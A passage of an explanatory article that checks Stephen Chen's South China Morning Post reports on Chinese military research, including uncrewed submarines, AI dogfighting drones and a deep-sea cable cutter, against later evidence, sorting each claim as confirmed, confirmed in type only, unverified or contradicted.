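# Stephen Chen's Reports on Chinese Military AI: What Was Later Confirmed

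## How Chen's stories are sourced and what counts as confirmation

Stephen Chen is the science news editor of the South China Morning Post (SCMP), an English-language newspaper in Hong Kong, where he has worked since 2006. He reports on Chinese research projects, many of them military, including undersea drones, hypersonic missiles, radar, and artificial intelligence for the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. On his author page, the newspaper credits him with many exclusives, "some highly controversial or shrouded in secrecy". Foreign news outlets and think tanks often pick up SCMP science stories because little else in English covers this research. The public usually learns only years later, if at all, whether the weapons exist and perform as reported.

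Of some forty stories that carried Chen's name between August 2025 and April 2026, about three in five dealt with military research. The others covered subjects such as rail tunnels, thorium reactors and a gold deposit in Xinjiang.

### Interviews and single papers

Most of Chen's military stories rely on either people doing the work or a research paper. In September 2025, for example, he reported that China had deployed a working prototype of a worldwide missile-warning system, and attributed this to scientists on the project. A January 2026 story described a drone with an ordinary infantry rifle that hovered 10 metres up, fired 20 single shots at a half-metre-square board 100 metres away and hit it every time. Those figures came from a peer-reviewed study. A story with no substantial source other than a paper can be called a "single-paper story".

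From the outside the two are hard to tell apart. "According to scientists involved in the project" sounds like an interview, but it can also mean that the scientists wrote it in their paper. An SCMP story of January 2024, about the PLA and the Chinese technology company Baidu, contained that very phrase. Zichen Wang compared the story with its source line by line in Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu*, and found nothing behind it except one journal article. (Pekingnology is Wang's newsletter on China.)

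Specialists can also misjudge how a story was sourced. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal, analysts at the London defence think tank RUSI, discussed an SCMP story about a simulated sea battle in RUSI's *The Humble Brag*. They assumed that the Chinese researchers had given the newspaper interviews, and inferred that the state had presumably encouraged or at least approved this. But the simulation also appeared in an academic paper. If the reporter worked only from that paper, the inference is weaker, though a defence institute would presumably need clearance to publish a paper too.

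Stories based on a single paper are hard for foreign readers to check. The papers are in Chinese, and the SCMP does not link to them. Readers have to search for them with Chinese keywords in the China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), a subscription database. Most of the papers have an English title and abstract, so a reader who finds the paper could catch the larger mismatches between it and the story.

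### The critique, and what can be said for the stories

In March 2025 Wang compared nine SCMP science stories from the previous twelve months with the papers they were based on. The resulting Pekingnology article, *Some Troubled Science Reporting at South China Morning Post*, criticizes the whole genre, mainly for presenting early designs as finished weapons. In April 2024 the SCMP reported that an "AI-controlled" water cannon would change the game in the South China Sea. The paper behind the story describes an algorithm that uses motion sensors and a camera to correct for the rocking of a ship. The researchers tested it on a cannon fixed to the ground, at what looks like a small river, and cut the aiming error by about a third.

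Another of the nine credited an ancient silk-weaving technique with solving the problem of cracked coatings on stealth fighters. The source was a four-page article in the journal *Knitting Industries*. Its four authors are from a university textile school, and one also works for a subsidiary of a state aerospace group. Some of the exaggeration here starts in the paper, where they declare, based on two laboratory tests, that their fabric already "meets the application requirements" for stealth materials.

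Wang also complains that the reporters consult no outside experts, and that they tie research to current events without evidence. In October 2024 the SCMP asked whether a giant whirlpool had caught the USS Connecticut, an American submarine that struck something in the South China Sea on 2 October 2021. The Chinese expedition that studied the whirlpool had finished its observations on 21 September. The story did concede that a connection was uncertain. But it also described the expedition as newly declassified, although the scientists had announced the study in 2018 and one of them had presented it at a livestreamed conference in January 2023. (In a story of August 2025, Chen gives a plainer cause for the accident, an uncharted seamount.)

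The most instructive of the nine may be an April 2024 radar story, which mentions the American F-22 stealth fighter 21 times. Pekingnology found no mention of the F-22 in the paper, which reports a computer simulation of how to share beams and power among several radars. Wang also could not find the headline figure, a 60,000-fold increase in the F-22's radar signature. The story gives the aircraft's signature as 1 square centimetre, and as 6 square metres under the new method, which is 60,000 times as large. The figure therefore seems to have been calculated from a public guess about a classified aircraft rather than measured.

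Wang deliberately names no reporter. Wang says a "tiny group" of bylines predominates, but blames editorial standards and asks others not to single out individuals either. This limits what the piece can show about Chen, because the SCMP has other science reporters (Dannie Peng, for one, joined in 2023) and Chen shares some bylines with colleagues. A fault in one of the nine stories counts against Chen only if his byline is on it.

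Some of the same habits appear in stories that are certainly his. The missile-warning story of September 2025 ran under the headline claim that China "fields Golden Dome prototype", a reference to the missile shield the United States has proposed. Further down, Chen describes the platform as "still in its early stages of development". Another story that month ran under a headline about an AI-powered radar that "cannot be jammed", but Chen writes further down that the story rests on "the limited data disclosed". Editors, not reporters, usually write newspaper headlines, but Chen is also an editor.

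The stories still have merit. Wang found the real paper behind each of the nine stories and posted the papers for readers. Few people outside China would otherwise hear of an article in *Knitting Industries* or a Chinese radar journal. Despite the criticism, Wang calls the SCMP the most essential global source of news on China.

Specialists have also used such stories as leads. Black and Kaushal at RUSI examined a simulation in which ten American stealth missiles attacked and sank a Chinese destroyer, and they focused on its assumptions. In the simulation the ship jammed the missile's radar, which implies that the PLA believes it can locate a stealthy missile very precisely. The modellers left out the guns and missiles that a real ship would fire in its own defence. Black and Kaushal also considered why anyone would publish the simulation. It might be a sales pitch, since the institute's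 parent company works on electronic warfare, or an attempt to sow doubt in Washington about a missile that worries the PLA. They could do this analysis without believing the story's claims, as long as they knew that the paper existed and roughly what was in it.

Neither Chen nor the SCMP appears to have publicly answered the 2025 critique. By then, the newspaper had corrected two of the stories that Wang objects to, one about Baidu and an August 2024 story that credited an advance in submarine communication to Huawei's coding method. In the second correction, the SCMP explained that the method is widely used and not exclusive to Huawei. The newspaper has not visibly changed its position on the undersea cable cutter, the first of Wang's nine cases, and a later article by Holly Chik still cites the device as an example of new technology.

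Chen's nearest thing to a reply is older and concerns a laser rifle. On 1 July 2018 the SCMP ran his story about the ZKZM-500, a "laser AK-47" from Xian that it said weighed about 3 kilograms, reached 800 metres and could cause "instant carbonisation" of human skin. Sceptics objected that no portable battery would supply enough power and that a laser beam weakens with distance. The National Interest's *Is China's New 'Laser' Rifle the Ultimate Weapon or a Paper Tiger?* pointed out that the story gave no power output. A few days later, in *‘Laser AK-47’?*, Chen set out the objections and answered them with the manufacturer's own footage, which showed the gun apparently burning through cardboard on a rooftop.

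The manufacturer's general manager then contradicted the most lurid claim. In an interview printed by the Taipei Times (2018), he said the weapon could set fire to hair or banners but could not carbonise skin and tissue. Joseph Trevithick had meanwhile reported in The War Zone's *No, China Hasn’t Built A Laser Assault Rifle That Can ‘Carbonize’ People* (2018) that Chinese forces had been experimenting for years with more than half a dozen hand-held laser "dazzlers", which temporarily blind people or disrupt optical sensors. Trevithick concluded that this weapon was probably another dazzler, perhaps able to do some damage if the user could hold the beam on one spot.

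### Four verdicts

The laser story contains claims of two sorts, and it would be a mistake to give them a single verdict. A general claim is that China is developing, or has, a certain type of weapon or software. A specific claim concerns one named system, test or performance figure. Either sort can receive any of these verdicts:

- Confirmed: later evidence that does not depend on the original source or story shows the claim to be true.
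- Confirmed in type only: systems of the kind described later appeared, but not the system or performance reported.
- Unverified: no independent evidence for or against the claim has turned up.
- Contradicted: the source paper, a published correction or later evidence shows the claim to be wrong.

The claim that China makes hand-held laser weapons is confirmed. The manufacturer has contradicted the claim of "instant carbonisation". The claim that the rifle can burn things 800 metres away remains unverified because the only footage came from the company selling it.

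A claim marked "unverified" may be true and still never be confirmed, because armed forces keep most performance figures secret. "Contradicted" covers two different failures. If a paper doesn't contain what the story attributes to it, the reporting is wrong, but the PLA may still have such a weapon from another programme. If later evidence shows that the weapon can't do what the paper claimed, the reporter may still have described the paper accurately.

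An invented example shows how parts of one story can get different verdicts. Suppose a single-paper story claims that a Chinese institute has built the Heron, a robot boat that tracked a submarine for 60 days without human help. Three years later, a robot boat of about the right size appears on a trailer in a Beijing parade. The parade confirms the general claim that China has naval robot boats. If the boat has a different name and comes from a different shipyard, the Heron is confirmed in type only. If the name on the hull is Heron, the parade confirms that the Heron exists. In both cases the tracking claim stays unverified, because a parade doesn't show whether the boat can follow a submarine. If someone then checks the paper and finds that the 60 days came from a computer simulation, the tracking claim is contradicted, even if the Heron exists.

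### What each kind of evidence can prove

A parade proves that an object exists, roughly how large it is and what the PLA calls it, but not its range, speed or reliability, and the object may be a mock-up. On 3 September 2025, trucks with loads marked "CJ-1000" drove through Tiananmen Square. Chinese state media described the CJ-1000 as a very long-range hypersonic cruise missile, but Chen noted that China had not officially disclosed its detailed specifications, and he turned to a PLA war game for hints. AI is even harder to confirm from a parade because spectators can't see the software inside a drone.

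State television footage of a drone taking off proves that it can take off, at least once. But the broadcaster picks the shots, and viewers can't tell whether software or an off-camera pilot is flying the aircraft. An interview proves only what the speaker said, and only if it is translated carefully. For example, the SCMP relied on a television interview with Rear Admiral Ma Weiming to report that Chinese nuclear submarines already used a very quiet "pump-jet" drive. Abigail Dawson and Matt Schrader write in *The "Red Flag River" Project and Media Inflation of PRC Threats*, a general critique published in China Brief in 2018, that the SCMP misinterpreted what Ma had said and that an American magazine then repeated the error.

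Satellite images have the great advantage of being independent of Chinese publicity. They can establish that an object of a certain length was at a certain pier on a certain day, but its purpose, crew and interior have to be inferred. In 2024 Western news organisations reported that a Chinese nuclear submarine had sunk at a shipyard near Wuhan. Defense One's *What reports got wrong about China’s ‘sunken nuclear submarine’* (2024) disputed this account. A satellite photograph of the yard from that June shows cranes mounted on barges, but other evidence is needed to establish what they were lifting and whether it had a reactor.

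The Pentagon's annual report to Congress on the Chinese military is better evidence that the PLA has a system in service, because the Pentagon can draw on classified intelligence. The report seldom includes that intelligence, so readers have to trust the Pentagon's judgement and pay attention to the wording, since "is developing" is a much weaker finding than "has fielded". The report is not necessarily independent of press coverage either. Dawson and Schrader warned in China Brief that much analysis of the PLA by people with access to secrets still relies heavily on open reporting. An official sentence that closely matches a newspaper story may therefore be based on the same research paper.

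An article that only repeats the SCMP doesn't confirm its story, even if the outlet is respected. Coverage of the deep-sea cable cutter shows how quickly one source can look like several. Bloomberg's item, reprinted as gCaptain's *China Discloses Powerful Deep-Sea Cable Cutter, SCMP Reports*, credits the SCMP. A commentary from Australia's Lowy Institute starts from the SCMP headline but doubts it. A later commentary from RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, links to the SCMP, CNN and the Lowy Institute one after another. All of this coverage of the cutter traces back to one paper in a Chinese engineering journal.

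Claims can also become exaggerated as outlets repeat them. China in Space's *Is China Really Arming Tiangong?* traces an SCMP story about "self-defence bots" for the Chinese space station to a ninety-minute public science talk, in which the speaker briefly mentioned the idea as speculation. The Indian broadcaster WION later reported that China was planning to arm the station and was violating the Outer Space Treaty. Corrections spread less widely than the original claims. Dawson and Schrader found that the outlets that had touted the laser rifle generally did not go back to report the doubts about it.

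## Undersea drones: the reports of 2018 and 2021 and later evidence

Three weeks after the laser rifle story, the SCMP ran one with much better sources. On 22 July 2018 Chen, in *China military develops robotic submarines to launch a new era of sea power*, reported that China was developing large submarines with nobody on board. Navies call such craft extra-large uncrewed underwater vehicles, or XLUUVs. The story makes five claims that later evidence can test:

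- China was developing large uncrewed submarines.
- It expected to deploy them in the early 2020s.
- They would cost relatively little.
- They would scout, lay mines or even make suicide attacks on enemy vessels.
- They could finish a mission without human help, although commanders would still decide whether to attack.

The story names one of its sources, Lin Yang, who was director of marine technology equipment at the Shenyang Institute of Automation, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. "Yes, we are doing it," Lin told the newspaper, as quoted in Inquirer Technology's *Chinese military creates AI submarines to challenge 'strategic advantage' of Western naval powers* (2018). Lin called the craft a countermeasure to similar American ones, refused to give specifications because they were sensitive, and said that an announcement would come "sooner or later, but not now". Defense One's *China's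 Robot Subs Will Lean Heavily on AI* adds that Lin ran the 912 Project, a classified programme to develop new military underwater robots by 2021.

Lin was in a position to know. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counts the Shenyang institute among three state institutions central to China's work on autonomous undersea vehicles. The claim about low cost, however, came from an unnamed researcher on a separate project, who also said the submarines would not carry nuclear weapons.

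Lin, a scientist on a classified programme, talked openly to an English-language newspaper. Elsa Kania, a specialist in Chinese military technology, told Defense One that this openness was presumably meant "for signaling and deterrent purposes", and added on Twitter that Lin must have had official permission. Zachary Keck, who quotes her tweet in Warrior Maven's *China may soon have a new weapon to help defend itself against enemy submarines*, thought China might be advertising the programme to make it look more advanced than it was. The trade publisher Shephard Media remarked in *China harbours 'giant' unmanned submarine aspirations* that the SCMP often gets exclusive access when this suits the Chinese authorities. The story could still be true, since a government can send a signal with a real weapon, but these possible motives are a reason to look for independent evidence.

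Two days after publication, Asia Times reported that the Chinese military had "slammed" the foreign coverage as overblown and confrontational. The article's specifics all come from the Global Times, a state-run Beijing newspaper, and an unnamed naval expert. The expert said that even if such a submarine had reached the experimental phase, it was "still far from actual deployment". State media played the story down, but the article cites no denial from the military. The Global Times itself noted that China was one of many countries developing uncrewed submarines.

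### From a 5-metre drone to a 45-metre one

The first hardware appeared at the National Day parade in Beijing on 1 October 2019, when the PLA showed a drone called the HSU001. Liu Zhen, a colleague of Chen's, had described it from the rehearsals as about a metre wide, just over five metres long and "unusually big". It was large for an underwater drone but much smaller than a submarine. Chen's sources had spoken of craft that would berth like ordinary submarines and carry missiles or torpedoes in a reconfigurable cargo bay. In *Chinese HSU-001 LDUUV*, the naval analyst H. I. Sutton (2019) judged the HSU001 to be mainly a reconnaissance craft, pointing to its twin propellers, which suit slow cruising near the surface. The parade showed that the Chinese navy had large underwater drones, but not that it had anything like the submarines in Chen's story.

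Satellite images gave better evidence because they do not depend on anything Lin told Chen. In 2022 Naval News, a trade site for which Sutton writes, identified two XLUUVs at the Sanya naval base on Hainan, an island province in the South China Sea. According to an Asia Times summary of the report, they had been there since March and April 2021, near a spot where China had earlier based midget submarines. The 2021 date matches the 912 Project's target year.

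By August 2025, at least five types of Chinese extra-large underwater drone (XLUUV) had been in the water for several years, according to Naval News' *What The World Is About To Learn About China's Extra-Large Underwater Drones*. Two designs then appeared at the Beijing parade of 3 September 2025, the slimmer one with "AJX002" painted on its side. In *China Is About To Go Public On Its Massive XLUUV Programme*, Sutton had already estimated that the slimmer drone was 18 to 20 metres long and little more than one metre in diameter, by comparing it in rehearsal photographs with the tank transporter towing it, whose dimensions are known.

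The parade commentary called the AJX002 an unmanned minelaying system. Naval News' *China's New Giant Underwater Drone Increases Naval Mine Threat Around Taiwan* explains why its build fits that description. It has a small sonar in the nose for avoiding obstacles but no visible sensor that could find an enemy ship, and it probably needs hundreds of metres to turn. It is therefore poorly suited to entering a harbour undetected but good enough for laying mines in open water. The other design, the HSU100, is about the same length but roughly twice as wide, with two retractable masts and a sonar array along its flank. In testimony to a commission that advises the US Congress on China, Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, took the masts and the wider body as signs of a reconnaissance role (Horowitz 2026, *China's Undersea Strategy*).

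China has not publicly shown its largest craft. In September 2025, Naval News' *China Moves Two Super-Sized 'XXL' Uncrewed Submarines To South China Sea* reported that two uncrewed submarines, each 40 to 42 metres long, were in trials off Hainan. Sutton's *Chinese Navy (PLAN) Extra-Large & Extra-Extra-Large Underwater Vehicles* put both at 45 metres. A year later, Sutton's *China's New Giant Submarine Drone Mothership* (2026) gave 35 metres for one and 45 for the other. Such differences are normal when analysts measure from satellite pictures. Analysts also infer that the craft have no crew, mainly because China keeps them in floating docks, which carry them out to sea and release them there.

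Sutton (2026), in *China's Innovative new Uncrewed Submarine Mothership*, describes a ship under construction in Shanghai that will carry the big drones. Its dry hangar is probably large enough for two to four of them. A cradle on twelve vertical legs can lower one drone at a time into the water through an open-bottomed well at the stern. In October a yard in Guangzhou launched a second ship with the same kind of lift. *Second Chinese Uncrewed Submarine Mothership* (Sutton, 2026) gives the first ship's length as about 205 metres and the second's as about 180. Two ships of that size suggest that the drones are more than a research project, though it is unclear whether the navy or the shipbuilders will operate the ships.

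Almost all of this open-source work is Sutton's, for Naval News or the Covert Shores website. Horowitz's testimony cites those articles for the largest craft, so it isn't independent evidence about them. Horowitz also wrongly says that at least one of the 40-metre designs appeared in the 2025 parade. The drones on the trailers were about half that length.

Rear Admiral Mike Brookes, the US Navy's intelligence director, testified to the same commission in March 2026. His *Testimony of RADM Mike Brookes* (2026) lists the HSU001 as probably suited to reconnaissance and the AJX002 as a potential minelayer. He says that Beijing "is pursuing" such vehicles, but does not mention the 35- and 45-metre craft. He also credits China with extra-large vehicle concepts for missions "ranging from reconnaissance and mine placement to one-way attacks". Chen's opening sentence in 2018 used similar wording,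 "from reconnaissance to mine placement to even suicide attacks". This may be a coincidence, but the match is too close to safely count Brookes's sentence as independent confirmation.

### Which of the 2018 claims held up

The satellite images and the 2025 parade each confirm the claim that China was developing large uncrewed submarines. The 912 Project itself remains unverified, because nothing links any of these craft to Lin's programme or institute.

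The early 2020s date was correct if "deployed" means in the water at a naval base, and in that sense the expert in the Global Times was too dismissive. The evidence for regular service is later and weaker. In December 2025, Naval News' *China's New Underwater Drones Could Threaten West Coast U.S.* stated that the winners of China's XLUUV trials were in operational service. It counted eight at the parade, five AJX002s and three HSU100s, including a spare of each, which suggests at least a small production run. But the article names no unit and describes no patrol, and three months later Brookes said only that Beijing "is pursuing" such vehicles. Regular service in the early 2020s is unverified. The 35- and 45-metre craft were still in testing in October 2026.

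China's own commentary confirms the minelaying mission, and the HSU100's sensors make reconnaissance very likely. No comparable evidence supports ramming. Torpedoes seem a more practical way to attack a ship. According to Horowitz, the Chinese company Poly Technologies exhibited the UUV-300, an 11.5-metre drone designed to launch torpedoes, at a 2024 arms fair in Kuala Lumpur.

The claim of low cost is unverified because China has published no prices. Chen's sources argued that a submarine without a crew can do without much of the stealth, safety equipment and comfort that people need. Horowitz likewise says that undersea drones are cheaper and faster to build than crewed submarines. This is plausible, but it repeats the general argument without giving a price. The argument is also weaker for larger drones. Naval News points out that very large ones cost more, take longer to build, are harder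 to maintain and need port facilities. The two motherships now add to the cost as well.

Autonomy is the hardest of the five to check from outside. Chen wrote that the submarines would go out, handle their assignments and return to base on their own. So far the largest ones don't leave port on their own. Sutton thinks China uses the floating docks partly because steering an uncrewed craft through a busy harbour is difficult. Cranes lift the AJX002 in and out of the water. The drones' ability to operate by themselves at sea is unverified.

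The story is also a little unclear about who decides to attack. In one passage, which Asia Times quotes, the submarines constantly make their own decisions, even to ram "a high-value target if necessary", but elsewhere commanders make the final decision. Both could be true if a commander approves the target before the submarine leaves. The AJX002 may have to work this way, because its antenna probably picks up a signal only at the surface. For the larger craft, Naval News suggests minelaying, or attacks inside zones where every ship counts as a target. That is an analyst's guess at sensible uses, and China has not published its rules.

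### The Harbin torpedo test

Chen's next big undersea story, *China reveals secret programme of unmanned drone submarines dating back to 1990s* (July 2021), rests on much less evidence. Its only source is a paper by Liang Guolong and colleagues at Harbin Engineering University, published in the university's own journal. Chen wrote that the paper had partly declassified a military-funded project. The central event was already eleven years old when Chen reported it.

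According to the SCMP, the researchers took a drone to sea in 2010 and programmed it to patrol a fixed route about 10 metres below the surface. They placed a dummy craft elsewhere to imitate a submarine's noise. When the drone's sonar picked up the noise, it switched to combat mode. It circled in a hexagonal pattern and pointed its sonar at different sounds, while software filtered out background noise and tried to identify the target. It then fired one torpedo, unarmed for safety, and hit the dummy. The researchers called this China's first attempt to simulate the tracking and sinking of a submarine in open water with no human involvement.

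The summary above the story puts the test in the Taiwan Strait. The text is more careful. The paper gave no precise location, but it contained a map with partial coordinates, and from these Chen inferred a site off Fujian province, "in or near" the strait. TWZ's *China Tested An AI-Controlled Submarine-Hunting Underwater Drone A Decade Ago* reproduced the map and said that the location could not be confirmed. (TWZ is The War Zone, which had earlier doubted the laser rifle.)

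TWZ also relays the doubts of David Hambling, who had written about the story for Forbes. He could not find the paper on the journal's website, so it was impossible at the time to compare it with the article. He also thought a university was unlikely to handle even an unarmed torpedo in early development tests, and suggested that the launch might have been simulated. Thomas Newdick of TWZ found this second point less convincing. The university began in 1953 as a PLA engineering institute, and civilian institutes in China often do military work.

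The size of the torpedo is harder to explain. Newdick notes that a drone that fires a full-sized one has to be large, perhaps comparable to the US Navy's 51-foot (16-metre) Orca. Yet the drone that the PLA paraded nine years after the test was the five-metre HSU001. Perhaps Hambling was right, or the torpedo was a small one, or the PLA was hiding a bigger drone.

Neither Hambling nor TWZ could confirm the test. The hit, the location and the story's opening claim that the drone "can recognise, follow and attack" an enemy submarine are all unverified. The AJX002 doesn't support these claims. It is probably armed, but it lays mines and has no visible means of hunting a submarine.

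### A wrong name in 2026

Chen returned to the subject on 5 April 2026 with *China not targeting US West Coast with ultra-large underwater drones* (Chen, 2026), whose headline attributes the denial to a "lead scientist". Four months earlier, Naval News had suggested that the largest drones, with an estimated range of 10,000 nautical miles, could blockade ports on the American west coast. That estimate came mainly from the published specifications of a similar-sized concept that a Chinese shipbuilder had displayed as a model at a defence show.

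The summary of Chen's story says that the 2025 parade showcased two models "approaching 20 metres", the HSU001 and the AJX002. The first was actually the HSU100. The HSU001 is a small reconnaissance drone from 2019 that is five metres long, so the error makes it seem nearly four times its actual length. Anyone who tracks these programmes by name could copy the error into a database.

The summary also mentions a classified craft more than 40 metres long, citing satellite images analysed by Western media. Chen is repeating the open-source analysts here, so the story is not Chinese confirmation of their work. The denial in the headline is about the drones' target, not whether they exist.

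### The deep-sea cable cutter

On 22 March 2025 the SCMP reported that China had unveiled a device for crewed and uncrewed submersibles that could cut armoured undersea cables at depths of up to 4,000 metres. Pekingnology reprints much of the article without a byline, in keeping with Wang's decision not to name reporters, so the verdict here applies to the newspaper and not to Chen personally.

The source was a paper by engineers at the China Ship Scientific Research Centre in the journal *Mechanical Engineer*. They built an electric cutter and tested it in a water tank with an underwater robotic arm, where it cut through armoured cable 60 millimetres thick. The story describes the pressure at 4,000 metres and then says that a titanium shell and oil-filled seals "prevent implosion", which reads like a test result. This was a design feature, and a tank test cannot show whether it works at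 400 atmospheres. The paper is the only evidence for the claim that China has a working prototype of a cable cutter, and the 4,000-metre depth is a design figure that was not demonstrated in the paper.

The story also says that this was the first time any country had "officially disclosed" such a tool. Wang objects that a government is unlikely to make an announcement in this journal, which charges its authors and promises a decision within five working days. That's fair, although the developers work at a state laboratory.

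Wang's argument also has a weakness. Wang cites the cutter's weight of only 5.14 kilograms and its 450-millilitre "fuel tank" as signs that it is rudimentary. But the cutter is electric, and the Chinese phrase refers to the volume of oil inside the casing, which presumably helps it withstand the pressure. The 5.14 kilograms is the cutter's weight in water. The paper's aim was to design a light, compact tool, so a low weight is not a sign of failure.

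A successful cut at 4,000 metres in the open sea would confirm the depth figure and weaken Wang's suggestion that the device was far from practical use, but the March 2025 story would still have misdescribed the test reported in the paper.

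## AI pilots and hypersonic weapons: what was tested and what came later

In January 2022, six months after the Harbin torpedo story, Chen reported in *Chinese AI team claims big win in battle to teach dogfights* that a team in Sichuan had built an AI that learned to dogfight 5,000 times faster than an American one. A dogfight is a close-range fight in which each aircraft tries to get behind the other. The team works at the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Centre, a PLA institute. Chen's source was almost certainly Zhou, Huang and colleagues' *Intelligent air combat decision making and simulation based on deep reinforcement learning* (2022), which the journal he names put online on Friday 28 January. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network practises a task many times and gradually favours the moves that earned it a reward.

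The figure of 5,000 seems to come from dividing one system's training total by the other's. The American system, from a Maryland company called Heron Systems, needed more than 4 billion rounds of training, while the Chinese one needed 800,000 simulations. But a "round" can mean a whole dogfight or a single decision within one, and Chen does not say which he means. If Heron counted decisions, the Chinese team counted dogfights, and each dogfight contained 5,000 decisions, then both systems had the same amount of practice.

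The results are hard to compare too. In 2020 Heron's system won all five of its simulated dogfights against a human pilot, while the Chinese drone won "most of its encounters" with a simulated jet. The claim of faster learning is unverified, and checking it would require training both systems on the same task. Chen did make clear that the whole test was a simulation.

### Ninety seconds over Sichuan

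The same institute then put an AI into a real aircraft. In March 2023 the South China Morning Post's *AI pilot beats human in landmark real-life dogfight, Chinese military researchers report* described a fight between two small uncrewed planes. An AI on board flew one of them, and a person on the ground flew the other by remote control. (It isn't clear who wrote this story, so the verdicts on it apply to the newspaper and not to Chen personally.)

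The human moved first, but the AI countered and got close behind. The human dived, hoping to lure the AI into the ground, but the AI waited for the human to pull up. The human also slowed suddenly and changed course to make the AI overshoot, but that failed too. The team called off the exercise after about 90 seconds because the human could not get away. The AI ran on an Nvidia Jetson TX2, a small computer module that US export controls did not cover, and made 1,000 decisions a second.

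The SCMP story is very probably based on Zhang, Zhou and colleagues' *Air combat maneuver decision-making test based on deep reinforcement learning* (2023). The paper appeared in the journal the SCMP names, which received it on 8 October 2022, and this fits the submission date given in the story. The paper's contact author is Huang Jiangtao, but the SCMP calls the project's leader "Huang Juntao". Futurism repeated the wrong name when it retold the story and credited the SCMP, so its version is not a second source for the dogfight.

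The SCMP describes one bout but does not say how many the team flew, so the AI may have won all the others or lost several. It also does not say how skilled the human was, or what the human could see from the ground, where a remote pilot normally depends on a camera and a radio link. The AI may have had the better view. It used data from sensors on the aircraft "or from the ground", so a ground station may have been sending it the opponent's position, which an enemy would not share in a real fight.

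The figure of 1,000 decisions a second measures how fast the computer ran, not how well it fought. An aircraft takes much longer than a millisecond to respond to its controls. It is quite plausible that two small drones fought and the AI won, but the result is unverified because the only evidence is the team's own account.

The PLA's interest in AI opponents has better support, from an earlier official source independent of the Sichuan team. In June 2021 the PLA Daily, the armed forces' own newspaper, reported that the PLA was training pilots against AI in a simulator. An experienced pilot named Fang Guoyu won at first, but the AI learned from each fight and in the end Fang could not beat it. Tate summarised the report for the defence publisher Janes in *Chinese air force applying artificial intelligence to air combat training*, noting that the newspaper gave no details of the scenarios,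 which Tate thought were mainly close-range. Fang's defeats don't confirm the result of the drone dogfight, because software in a simulator doesn't have to cope with wind, faulty sensors or a real risk of crashing.

### "Almost any fighter jet"

The SCMP's broadest claim in March 2023 was that the AI "can operate on almost any fighter jet in the PLA hangar", on the grounds that its decisions did not depend on any particular plane's hardware. Software that only chooses manoeuvres can in principle move from one aircraft to another. But a fighter and a small drone differ in speed, turning circle and the point at which they stall. The AI would have to learn which manoeuvres work in the new aircraft, and other software would have to turn its choices into control movements. The researchers, as quoted in the same story, claimed only to have proved the "engineering feasibility" of the technology.

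There is still no public evidence that a Chinese AI has flown a full-size fighter in a dogfight. Chen wrote in May 2024 that China was still testing AI-controlled drones against human-controlled ones when American test pilots had already flown trials with their dogfighting AI.

The team's later work is also modest. Zhang Sheng and Huang Jiangtao co-wrote *Intelligent flight control test of unmanned aerial vehicle* (Quan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which reports a flight test on a scaled model aircraft. The neural network controlled only the elevator and the thrust, which set the model's pitch and speed, and the paper reports that the flight "preliminarily" verified it. This was a different problem, because the network flew the aircraft and did not choose tactics. Still, a team with an AI ready for almost any fighter would have little reason to test such limited control on a model, unless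 it was keeping the more advanced work secret.

*Decision-making and confrontation in close-range air combat based on reinforcement learning*, by researchers from Northwestern Polytechnical University and a PLA unit, describes a related weakness in existing methods, which "often lack strategic depth and generalization" in complex environments. An AI moving from a drone to a fighter would need a lot of generalization, the ability to handle situations that training did not cover. The claim about almost any fighter is unverified, and the limited evidence leans against it.

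The United States has carried out the kind of test that is missing for China. In December 2022 an AI flew a modified F-16 against computer-generated enemies, with a human pilot on board to oversee it. In 2023 it faced a crewed F-16 in the air and came within about 610 metres of it, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Top Gun vs AI Fighter Jet Aerial Combat First Reveal*, but the Americans did not disclose which aircraft had the advantage. These flights show that an AI can handle a real fighter in a mock dogfight, but they are not evidence that a Chinese AI can do so.

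China has combat drones that such an AI might fly. According to Naval News' *Chinese Military Parade Details New Naval Missiles, Drones* (2025), the aviation segment of the September 2025 parade was dominated by four designs that observers call "loyal wingmen", drones meant to accompany crewed fighters. The parade also included a new version of the GJ-11, a stealthy flying wing. Two of these carried the numbers 21 and 22, which may mean they were working aircraft and not mock-ups. *China accelerates air combat modernisation* (Kadidal, 2025) treats the parade as the first in a series of disclosures about previously unknown aviation programmes.

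NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defence ministry, goes further and suggests that China may be bringing its stealth drones into service faster than the United States, if the equipment and the official explanations are taken "at face value". None of this shows whether the software only follows a fixed route, fights by itself, or does something in between.

### The AI that explains itself

In May 2024, Chen reported in *Breaking the black box* that scientists in Xian had dealt with one of the main objections to AI pilots. Most modern AI is a "black box", meaning that people cannot easily see how it reaches its answers, and a pilot may not want to trust it in combat. The new system could supposedly explain its decisions during a battle, and Chen concluded that China had overcome "a hurdle that has baffled militaries for years". In the headline the scientists "solve" the problem, but in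 the summary below it they are still "creating" the system.

Two years later, Quan and colleagues wrote that a lack of confidence in "black box" neural networks was "the main obstacle to practical application". Three of the five authors work at universities in Xian, where Chen had placed the breakthrough. The Xian system may still do what Chen described, because their paper is about flight control rather than combat tactics, and a system could explain its decisions and still not be trusted. The specific claim is therefore unverified. The general claim that China had overcome this obstacle is contradicted, because Chinese researchers in the same field still described it as the main one in 2026. Other researchers had also been working on the problem. *Interpretable DRL-based Maneuver Decision of UCAV Dogfight* (2024) appeared two months after Chen's story, but nothing links it to the system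 he described.

Headlines about air-combat AI did not become more cautious. One example is The Star's *China's red-eye AI just killed human pilots' last hope to win* (2025), from a Malaysian newspaper; whether Chen wrote the story is unclear. It describes software that watches an enemy aircraft in infrared and anticipates a turn within milliseconds of seeing its control surfaces move, "leaving no window for evasion". (Control surfaces are the hinged panels that steer an aircraft.)

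The sensor it cites has a resolution of 0.375 milliradians, or about 3 metres at a distance of 8 kilometres. That is roughly the size of a fighter's tailplane, so it is hard to see how the sensor could detect the panel tilting at that range. The prediction might work better at closer range. The researchers stressed that their system was meant to improve fire control, not to carry out fully autonomous strikes. It helps to aim a weapon, so it isn't an AI pilot. The claim that it leaves no escape is unverified.

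### A cheap chip in a Mach 7 vehicle

An Nvidia module closely related to the one in the drone dogfight appears in a story about hypersonic weapons, which travel at more than five times the speed of sound. In April 2024 the SCMP reported that Chinese researchers had installed the module, a low-cost Jetson TX2i sold online, in an aircraft capable of more than Mach 7. According to the summary, the chip had increased the vehicle's range and stability. This is also one of the nine stories that Pekingnology checked without naming reporters, so the verdict again applies to the newspaper rather than to a particular reporter.

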